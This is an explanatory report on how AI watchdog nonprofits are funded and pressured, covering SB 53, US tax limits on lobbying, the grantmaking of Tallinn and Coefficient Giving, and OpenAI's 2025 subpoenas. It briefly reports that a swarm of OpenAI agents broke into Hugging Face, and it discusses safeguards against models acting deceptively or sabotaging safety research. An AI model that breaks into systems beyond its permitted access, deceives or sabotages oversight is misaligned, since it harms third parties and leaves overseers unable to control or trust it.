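# Funding dependence and legal pressure on AI watchdog nonprofits

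## Who watches AI developers, and who pays for it

An AI watchdog nonprofit monitors the companies that build advanced AI systems and publishes what it finds. Some watchdogs also campaign or lobby. Much of the work is checking whether a developer has followed its safety framework, which is its published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The groups are small, and most depend on philanthropy. They have also drawn legal attention. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to an NBC News count cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*.

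### Why someone outside has to look

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. For years, little besides reputation held them to these frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with $500 million or more in yearly revenue must now publish a framework and follow it, and they must not mislead the public about whether they do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 and by August 2026 was calling for the law to go further.

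Even under SB 53, the developer decides which commitments to include in its framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. Such changes are easy to miss if nobody kept the old version, and a company faces no consequences for breaking a commitment until someone compares its conduct with the text and reports the breach publicly.

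In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, challenged OpenAI over its newly released coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Midas Project pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. If it had not, the Midas Project argued, it had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law.

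OpenAI rejected this. It said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Neither its tests nor its internal experts, it said, had found such autonomy in the model. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had only proxy tests for autonomy, not a definitive measure. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, so the company could not show that the new one lacked the ability. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

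The Midas Project, a tiny organization, needed a few days to publicly accuse OpenAI of violating a new law, based on a passage in a policy document. But it could argue only from what OpenAI had published. It could not run the internal autonomy tests that OpenAI based its defence on, and outside monitoring generally has this weakness.

### Four watchdogs in outline

**The Midas Project** is a US nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded in early 2024. Late that year he was its only full-time employee, and the group still describes most participants in its campaigns as unpaid volunteers. Its best-known products are the Seoul Tracker, which checks whether companies have kept a pledge they made at a 2024 summit in South Korea, and The OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership.

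**Encode** is a US advocacy group that Sneha Revanur started in 2020, while she was in high school. Its staff page lists ten people, seven of them in Washington. Encode works mainly on legislation, and says it helped pass SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on AI safety. It also files amicus briefs, which are legal arguments in lawsuits to which it is not a party.

**SaferAI**, founded in 2023 and based in France, rates AI developers' safety frameworks and helps write standards, including the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. A funding appeal on Manifund, a website where projects publicly seek grants, lists six staff, several of whom have worked in risk management, policy or aviation standards.

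**AI Lab Watch** is one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, and a website. He launched it in 2024 without incorporating it and without funding. Its main product was a scorecard of what AI companies do about safety, and Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025.

### Monitoring, rating, campaigning and lobbying

People call all four groups "watchdogs", but the groups do different jobs, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fund or sue one.

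Monitoring AI developers means comparing their conduct with their promises. Sixteen companies had pledged to adopt policies with "red line" risk evaluations, and for the Seoul Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) checked each company against the components of that pledge. Most fell short on at least one component, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI. Anyone with the documents can repeat such a check and dispute the result.

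Rating relies more on the rater's judgement. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that SaferAI scored frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 percent where a framework does not mention the principle to 100 percent for exemplary practice. Someone has to decide what earns a score in between, such as 40 percent. When Stein-Perlman relaunched his own scorecard, he acknowledged in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

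Watchdog campaigns try to change how a company behaves. The Midas Project gathered more than 10,000 signatures on a joint open letter demanding answers from OpenAI about its restructuring. An earlier campaign against an AI coding startup achieved little. It asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the company released an acceptable use policy instead.

Groups that lobby legislators also have a reason to stay on speaking terms with the companies they target. Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur in May 2026, describes her having to decide how hard to push back against a company she would be negotiating with for years. A group that only publishes trackers has less of this problem.

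Funders notice the difference in tone. Johnston wrote on Manifund that, according to feedback the Midas Project had received, some institutional funders find such adversarial work hard to support because of the reputational and legal risk. He added, however, that no potential funder had ever given him specific constructive feedback. By contrast, the grantmaker Adam Gleave praised SaferAI on Manifund as a reputable source on standards and gave it most of his remaining budget.

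Under US law, a false statement of fact that harms a company can be grounds for a defamation suit, but a grade based on disclosed facts usually counts as opinion. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex therefore carried more legal risk than a low score would have. The Constitution strongly protects talking to legislators, but an opponent can still ask about it. Landymore reports that, according to Johnston, OpenAI's demand to the Midas Project covered every congressional office the group had spoken to.

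### How the money arrives

A general-support grant lets an organization spend on whatever it judges most useful, while a project grant pays for a named piece of work. The difference matters a lot to a watchdog because it can't predict when a breach will happen. A group that relies on project grants may have money for next year's report but none to respond when a company rewrites its framework without announcing it. A project funder also has a say in the choice of subject before the work starts. In practice the two types overlap. SaferAI, for example, asked for general support on Manifund but also listed what the next $300,000 would buy, starting with machine-learning researchers.

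Individual donations come with fewer conditions but are less predictable. The Midas Project relied on them early on because institutions hesitated. Its fundraising page, *The Midas Project*, rules out direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leadership. This exclusion doesn't cover outside investors in those companies, although the group reserves the right to decline any gift that could compromise its independence.

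New groups often begin under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit receives donations on a project's behalf and handles the accounts. The project doesn't have to wait for its own tax status, but it depends on the sponsor, and its income is reported as part of the sponsor's public accounts. Encode may have worked this way. Longterm Wiki's *Encode Justice*, an entry under the group's earlier name, lists it as a project of an organization called Future Incubator, though the entry is machine-compiled and weak evidence on its own. Congress.wiki, which draws on lobbying filings, lists Encode AI Corporation as a nonprofit in its own right that has hired a lobbying firm.

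### What US tax law permits

The Midas Project is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Johnston said most mainstream philanthropic funders require this status. Encode AI Corporation is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization, whose donors generally get no deduction.

In return, the charity accepts limits on its political activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, it may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent, while a 501(c)(4) group may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Lobbying can even be a 501(c)(4) group's sole activity, according to the IRS, the US tax agency.

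By default, lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. This limit is vague because the law never defined "substantial", according to *Measuring Lobbying Activities*, a guide for nonprofits. A charity can instead file a one-page form and accept a limit set by a fixed scale. The figures below combine the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* with the fuller scale in Political Law Briefing (2026).

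| Charity's yearly spending on its exempt purposes | What it may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20 percent |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000, plus 15 percent of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000, plus 10 percent of the amount over $1 million |
| Over $1.5 million | $225,000, plus 5 percent of the amount over $1.5 million, to a maximum of $1 million |

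At most a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. A charity that spends $400,000 a year could spend up to $80,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $20,000 on appeals to the public. If it overspent by $10,000, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $2,500.

These limits barely affect monitoring. Tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, so asking a senator to vote for SB 53 counts towards the allowance, but reporting that a developer has broken its framework does not. A watchdog that only publishes trackers and ratings can easily operate as a charity. One that wants to shape legislation, as Encode does, has good reason to choose the other form and give up the deduction.

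### What a Form 990 shows

Most US nonprofits file a Form 990, an annual tax return that the public can read. ProPublica, a news organization, hosts millions of them in a free database. ProPublica's *Midland Visions 2000*, which covers a charity with no connection to AI, shows revenue of $1.72 million in 2025, expenses of $2.39 million and net assets of $3.51 million. A reader can use these figures to estimate the charity's runway, which is how long it could operate on the money it already has. If all income stopped, this charity could operate for about eighteen months, or less if some of its assets are hard to sell, as buildings can be.

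Nonprofit Issues' *What exactly can a (c)(4) do in elections?* notes that donor lists are confidential for both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) groups. A reader of a watchdog's Form 990 can therefore see that its income halved, but not which donors left or whether the largest donor owns shares in an AI company. Private foundations list their grants on their own returns, so some donors can be identified that way. The smallest nonprofits file only a short electronic notice with no accounts. A French nonprofit such as SaferAI would not ordinarily file a Form 990 at all, and SaferAI has said that it cannot publish a detailed list of its funders.

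### How small these budgets are

In late 2024, Johnston estimated that the Midas Project had about $50,000, including pending grants, which would last about a year. Its largest institutional grant had been $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed largely by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The group is an example of funding dependence, which means relying on so few funders that losing one would force cuts or closure.

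SB 53 applies to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, ten thousand times the Midas Project's $50,000 budget at the time. The Midas Project was then trying to raise another $119,000. Had it raised the full amount, the threshold would still have been about three thousand times its budget. OpenAI's revenue is far above the threshold, so the gap between it and the Midas Project is much wider.

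### Independence and persistence

A watchdog is independent to the extent that its choice of targets and its findings aren't influenced by who pays it or who could take it to court. It is persistent if it can keep monitoring at a steady rate for years. A group can have one quality without the other. AI Lab Watch, for example, had no funder to please but lasted less than a year and a half.

The clearest sign of damage to a watchdog's independence would be that it softens or withdraws a published finding after pressure, with no new fact to explain the change. The absence of new facts matters because honest raters revise their work all the time. Stein-Perlman, for example, rebuilt his whole scorecard in 2025 to bring it up to date. A decision to drop a target is harder to detect because the report is never written. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech for fear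 of legal cost or exposure. Evidence for it has to come from what staff say about their own decisions, or from a group that stops covering a company while it continues to cover the company's rivals.

A tie to an interested funder does not by itself prove that a watchdog has lost its independence. Crozier (September 2026) charged in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic stand behind organizations warning about AI. To show that such a group had lost its independence, a critic would need to find it treating Anthropic more leniently than it would treat other developers on the same evidence. This test would miss the bias that arises when funders pick groups that already share their views. Those groups never have to change a finding, but the funders' choices bias which watchdogs exist.

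Persistence is easier to observe. Losing a funder counts as damage if cuts follow, and so does diverting staff time. The same legal demand does more harm to a smaller group. Encode has a general counsel on staff, but when an organization's only employee spends a day searching old messages at a lawyer's request, no monitoring gets done. A group may be less secure than its financial runway suggests, because people may quit before the money runs out. Johnston wrote that he might rather wind the Midas Project down than run it indefinitely at its 2024 size.

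A halt in publication is the clearest sign, but it does not show why the work stopped. In his notice, Stein-Perlman mentions neither money nor legal threats. He says only that he might return or hand the site to someone else.

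## Funders with stakes in the companies being watched

Two of the people whose fortunes pay for outside scrutiny of AI were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021. It announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led the round and that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had taken part, but it did not say how much either man invested. By June 2026 the company was valued at $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public, according to Fortune (2026).

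A watchdog that depends on funding from Tallinn or Moskovitz could therefore, in principle, cost its funder money by publishing a damaging finding about Anthropic. It could also help its funder by damaging OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

### Jaan Tallinn, investor and critic

Tallinn says he invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was dangerous. He told Semafor in a 2023 interview, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, including DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He had hoped to steer the technology towards safety, but by then he thought this plan had failed.

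Tallinn liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but worried from the start that Anthropic would speed up the race by adding one more competitor. He did not take a board seat, and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. Staying off the board limited Tallinn's part in running the company, but he still had a financial interest in it.

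Tallinn has since described his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that investing in Anthropic signalled approval, and says this gave him pause. But he thinks the founders would have raised the same money elsewhere, and that the world would not obviously be better if he had refused. He also sees the investments as a kind of hedge, because his holdings are worth most when AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work needs more money.

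The hedge explains why a worried philanthropist might own AI shares, but not whether the groups he funds can judge Anthropic freely. His public remarks are better evidence of that. He told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than the other labs he had seen, but that he wasn't sure it should be building such systems, or that anyone should. He was also disappointed that it had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. A grantee who read the interview would have little reason to expect trouble for criticizing Anthropic.

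### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses its grants

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Other people help decide which watchdogs receive it, although he helps choose those people. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

To be evaluated, an application almost always needs a speculation grant, an advance that also guarantees a full evaluation. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the "speculators" who approve these advances, based on the fund's mission, Tallinn's published priorities and their own judgement. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure covers only applications that were evaluated, so it is not an acceptance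 rate.

A panel of "recommenders" then studies the applications. Tallinn picks the recommenders from a list of candidates, partly for variety of outlook and partly at random. They declare their conflicts of interest and vote on how to handle them. For every applicant, each recommender enters a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For a one-person watchdog, a recommender might rate the first $100,000 very highly because it pays a salary, and the fourth $100,000 much lower.

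Tallinn enters similar functions for the recommenders, to express how much he would defer to each. The software simulates many ways of dividing the money and produces a set of grants. In 2025 Tallinn could then make final adjustments.

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in total. These are some of the groups that monitor AI companies, test their models or campaign on the risks:

| Recipient | Total recommended | Part conditional on matching donations |
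|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | None |
| Encode | $516,000 | None |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that nobody should be building superhuman AI now. AI Lab Watch stopped updating its scorecard in the same year, so a lack of money alone may not explain why it stopped. The Midas Project is not on the list, but the list is incomplete and does not show who applied, so its absence could mean a rejection, a late addition or no application.

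The round had a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness, with three each. Encode got $504,000 of its $516,000 from the Freedom recommenders, and SaferAI got almost all of its money from the same three people. With different Freedom recommenders, both groups might have received very little.

The breakdown also offers a rough check on conflicts of interest. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both recommenders on the main track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The Freedom track recommended $1.56 million. This is what one would expect if the two men had stayed out of the decision about their employer. The wider problem remains that evaluators and applicants in such a small field often know each other.

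The Survival and Flourishing Fund has taken some steps to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn. He pledges to match other donors' gifts up to a limit, and applicants who accept this arrangement get a boost in the evaluation. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund also published recommendations beyond what Tallinn would pay for, hoping that other donors would fund them. But matching pledges make a grantee's funding less certain. METR could count on only $120,000 of its $548,000 unless it found outside money.

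The fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. It has set aside $6 million to $12 million of this for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which leaves $14 million to $28 million for the main round, where AI watchdogs would normally apply. This is less than the 2025 total. But the fund estimated only $10 million to $20 million for the 2025 round and gave far more, so the 2026 estimates may be a poor guide to what it will spend.

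### Dustin Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is much larger. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion, most of it from the Facebook fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that about half of this goes to global health charities, and Coefficient calls that increase a one-off.

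Coefficient has funded a nonprofit that later helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI. In November 2025 it gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. The following July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

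So an organization funded largely by an Anthropic investor examined the worst known incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI invited it in and evidently didn't think the funding disqualified it. But an invited investigator also depends on the company it is investigating for access.

Coefficient has personal ties to Anthropic as well as financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company (Fortune, 2025). He later led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer. Transformer, an AI policy publication, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

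Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said it was definitely not the "Anthropic Foundation" when Smith raised that impression. He did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and he said it tried to stay on collegial terms. His reply addresses the feud between the two companies' chief executives but not Moskovitz's investment or Karnofsky's marriage.

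Coefficient has been more direct about its own size. In an October 2025 post, it conceded that it held a concentrated share of the philanthropic money for AI safety and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. It had already started looking for other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* explained that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, was nearing the level of spending its founders wanted. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient, partly to set itself apart from Good Ventures, and set up separate funds that outsiders can join.

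More donors should make Coefficient less dependent on one couple, but they may not make it less dependent on Anthropic, because the most obvious new donors for AI safety are the people who work there. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors in the last few years, but this was for global health and wellbeing.

### The money from Anthropic's founders and staff

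All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer used a Forbes estimate that each of them owned about 1.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the pledges came to about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together. At its June valuation of $965 billion, the total would be near $96 billion, minus whatever the founders lost to dilution when the company sold new shares.

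These amounts are far larger than watchdogs' current funding. One percent of the lower estimate would be $378 million, more than ten times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

Employees also have money to give. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion in shares. Chief executive Dario Amodei and fellow co-founder Jack Clark have publicly pledged to donate at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities, and according to Transformer, dozens or hundreds of their colleagues have probably done the same.

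None of these promises is a grant yet. The 10 percent pledge is not legally binding, share prices can fall, and rich people often take years to start giving large amounts. Most of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention.

Under Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as the AI safety community, and that their donations could become a major source of income for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still get most of its budget from employees who own them.

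The possible recipients differ in which donations they accept. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has been stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety have no published policy on donations from developers' employees. Tarbell, the nonprofit that publishes Transformer, turns down personal donations from such employees as well as corporate money.

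Neither METR's stated rule nor the Midas Project's mentions investors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended METR for a grant of Tallinn's money. Omitting investors may be sensible, since an investor has no say over a company's safety decisions unless he also sits on its board. Or the groups may have omitted them because few funders would remain if investors were excluded.

Donor advisers make it harder to see where a gift came from. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project help rich donors fund AI safety, and Transformer expects all three to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gives to a pooled fund that pays a watchdog, the watchdog's accounts may show only the fund. A rule against money from a developer's staff works only if the fund reports whose money it is passing on.

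### The OpenAI Foundation and funders without a stake

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's philanthropic arm, is the nonprofit that controls the company. The October 2025 restructuring left it with a stake of about 26 percent. TNW reports that it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. One of its main areas is "AI resilience", and Berger says Coefficient has also funded a lot of work there. The foundation hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease.

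A grant from the OpenAI Foundation would create a more direct conflict for a watchdog than one from Tallinn, because the foundation has formal power over the company the watchdog would be checking. Tallinn led a funding round but stayed off the board. However, the foundation's name makes its connection to the company obvious.

Companies also give directly. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, and the large developers have paid into the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants for independent research.

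Some funders, such as Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, have no publicly known stake in a leading AI developer. A watchdog they fund avoids the suspicion that its findings might affect the value of the funder's shares. But these funders still have opinions about which risks matter and which groups deserve money. If Omidyar Network were a watchdog's only donor, losing the grant would hurt the watchdog as much as losing a sole donor that owned shares in an AI developer.

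### How money can bend a watchdog without an instruction

No public evidence shows that Tallinn, Moskovitz or their grantmakers have told a watchdog to drop a finding about Anthropic, but funders can influence a watchdog without giving such an order.

A funder's stake in an AI company can affect which groups it chooses to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing her money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone proves little, because every grantmaker turns down most applicants. But Transformer also expected that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI would get little from the sale of Anthropic shares, while groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible would do well.

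*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main source of money for the groups that oversee it. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar, and "Moloch" is a name for a bad outcome that many people produce together without wanting it.) The essay argues that thousands of employees, each giving to groups they find sensible, would together leave the groups that threaten their employer short of money, without anyone directing them to. Employees disagree with one another, and some may well give to the company's harshest critics. But the essay argues that they need to agree only enough to shift the total, and that people who share a workplace, friends, advisers and a financial interest probably will.

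Tallinn's grants are evidence against this theory, at least in his case. The 2025 round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants Anthropic to stop its central work, and less than a quarter of that for AI Lab Watch. An investor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to fund MIRI. Anthropic's employees have not yet given enough to allow the same test.

The choice of projects is harder to check. Tallinn publishes his priorities before each round, so a watchdog that needs the money may propose a study that fits them and drop another idea. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. If Anthropic's donors share this view, an applicant has a reason to offer a technical evaluation rather than a campaign against the next model. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduces the problem by giving general support, but groups still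 have to win the grant first.

A watchdog may also go easy on a company out of friendship or caution, and outsiders would not see it happen. Transformer quotes a forum user who predicted that donors who work in AI would be reluctant to act against the companies that pay them. Grantees might be similarly reluctant to act against their donors.

Some people with ties to these funders do publicly criticize Anthropic. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which gave Anthropic no better than a C+ in July 2026. No other company did as well, which could be a sign of favouritism, or Anthropic may simply have been the best of a poor group. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, its own main funder, in an article about how Anthropic's wealth might compromise the groups that watch it. A publication afraid of its funder would not have done this, although one article isn't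 enough to tell what the others left out.

The funders disclose a good deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations with each recipient's name and the amount from each track, and Transformer names its donors when it writes about them. This information lets readers discount a suspicious finding, but it doesn't help them account for reports that a watchdog never wrote.

Losing a grant may do more damage than any of this, because it can happen without any bias. A group that received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in one round has to apply again for the next, and the fund warns that past support does not guarantee more. The recommenders change, and a round takes six to eight months. If Encode lost its $516,000 because a new Freedom panel had other interests, it would have to find the money elsewhere or cut its work. Its staff might also wonder whether something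 they had published caused the loss, and they might never find out. That uncertainty could make people careful about what they publish, even if the funder had never considered their criticism.

The field has already been through one sudden loss of funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised grants to many nonprofits in the effective altruism movement before FTX collapsed in 2022. Some groups had relied on money that never came, and others faced demands to return what they had received. FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. According to Fortune, its stake later sold for $884 million, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

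Jeff Kaufman, who works on biological threats at a nonprofit, argues that gifts from Anthropic's staff would be safer because the staff earned their shares legitimately and no court would claw the donations back. He is probably right about the money already received, but TNW worries about future donations. If much of the budget for scrutinizing AI comes from shares in AI companies, a crash in their value would cut it, perhaps just when the case for scrutiny was strongest.

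TNW's argument and Tallinn's hedge start from the same correlation but reach opposite conclusions. Tallinn is right if high share prices go with fast and dangerous progress, while TNW is right if a crash leads desperate companies to cut corners on safety. Both could happen at different times, and a watchdog with only a few months of funding left would suffer in a crash regardless of the long-run average. For now, the danger is smaller than TNW's account implies, because Coefficient's money still comes mostly from a Facebook fortune and the large sums expected from Anthropic wealth have not yet arrived.

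An investor may welcome scrutiny of his own company, although all of these worries depend on his wanting it left alone. If Tallinn invested in Anthropic because he thought it would be careful, a watchdog that catches it being careless helps him. An investor may also want the company's rivals watched closely, for safety, profit or both. A conflict of interest would be hardest to spot in reports on rivals, because the findings could all be true. A group that published ten reports on OpenAI and none on Anthropic would mislead its readers even if every report were accurate.

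### The charge that safety groups work for Anthropic

Critics of AI regulation have turned these connections into a broader accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would favour it. In a September 2026 article, Crozier extended the suspicion to nominally independent groups. OpenAI pursued a related theory in its 2025 subpoenas, mostly about another competitor, Elon Musk.

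The best evidence for the accusation is political. By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, including Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. Transformer counted another $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to the campaigns of Bores and three other politicians, including Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Encode says it helped pass both laws. So Anthropic, its employees and at least one watchdog have all supported the same small set of bills and politicians.

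That is an alliance on policy, and Anthropic's part in it is public. Critics can reasonably describe a group that depends on Anthropic's political money as an arm of Anthropic's politics. But Public First Action doesn't monitor anyone's safety framework. To extend the charge to Encode or the Midas Project, a critic has to show that Anthropic's money or wishes reached them and changed what they did. A shared position on SB 53 isn't enough, because a group that thought AI was dangerous would support the bill whatever Anthropic said.

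The movement also predates Anthropic, which counts against the idea that the company created it. Tallinn became worried about AI in March 2009 after a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about it. Anthropic was founded twelve years later, and Open Philanthropy was also funding AI safety work before then. Anthropic's founders came from a community that already held these beliefs and already had funders.

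Sacks and Crozier see groups that want regulation as Anthropic's helpers, while Elmore thinks Anthropic's friends keep money from the groups that want regulation most. Both claims could be true if the funders favoured moderate regulation and passed over everyone else. Tallinn's support for MIRI doesn't fit that pattern, but Coefficient's choices might. Outsiders would need to see which applications Coefficient rejected to find out.

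The public evidence shows a small social world whose members marry, hire and fund one another, so "front" is the wrong word for it. This is still a problem because many of the people who watch Anthropic share its view of what could go wrong with AI, and they may all miss the same things.

### Telling influence from shared belief

If a watchdog and its funder agree about Anthropic, the funder may have shaped the watchdog's view, or it may have chosen to fund the watchdog because they already agreed. Published reports look the same either way, but a few kinds of evidence could show which happened.

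One test would compare the groups over time. If Anthropic lists its shares, its employees will be able to sell far more of them, and large donations may follow. METR and Tarbell have said they will refuse at least some of this money, while other groups will take it. Researchers could record how each group treats Anthropic and OpenAI before the listing and again two years later. If the groups that took the money became gentler with Anthropic and the others did not, shared beliefs would be a poor explanation for the change, since all the groups held similar beliefs at the start.

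The comparison would be imperfect, because groups that refuse money may be stricter by temperament and Anthropic's conduct might change over the same period. It would help if several raters scored the same documents against the same criteria, with the company's name removed where possible. If a rater with no ties to Anthropic's investors also ranked the company first, the Future of Life Institute's grades would look less like favouritism.

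The funders themselves have better evidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists the amounts from each track and the total, but it doesn't show Tallinn's final changes separately. If the fund published the figures from before and after those changes, anyone could check whether critics of Anthropic tended to lose money at that stage. A list of rejected applications would allow the same check for the earlier stages, but many applicants would not want their rejections made public, and the fund promises to limit how it shares their material.

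Private messages would be the best evidence of whether funders influence a watchdog's work. An email in which an employee suggests dropping a report because a donor might object would settle the question for that report. Watchdogs rarely volunteer such messages, but a subpoena can force them to search for them, even if none exist, and hand over any they find.

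## OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to its nonprofit critics

OpenAI subpoenaed the nonprofits while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found it in 2015 and now runs a competitor, xAI. During discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence, either side can use a subpoena to legally require people or groups outside the case to provide documents or testimony. OpenAI used its subpoenas to ask whether Musk or Meta was backing the groups that opposed its restructuring. It also asked for donor lists, documents about OpenAI's governance and messages about state legislation, and most of the controversy is about these broader requests.

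### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of shifting the organization, without his knowledge, towards making money. He first sued in early 2024, and that August he filed *Musk v. Altman* in a California federal court. xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has worked for several of Musk's companies, later joined him as plaintiffs.

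Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request in March 2025 because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* describes such relief as extraordinary and rarely granted. Fortune (2025) reports that she nevertheless offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake. Encode had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also filed a brief.

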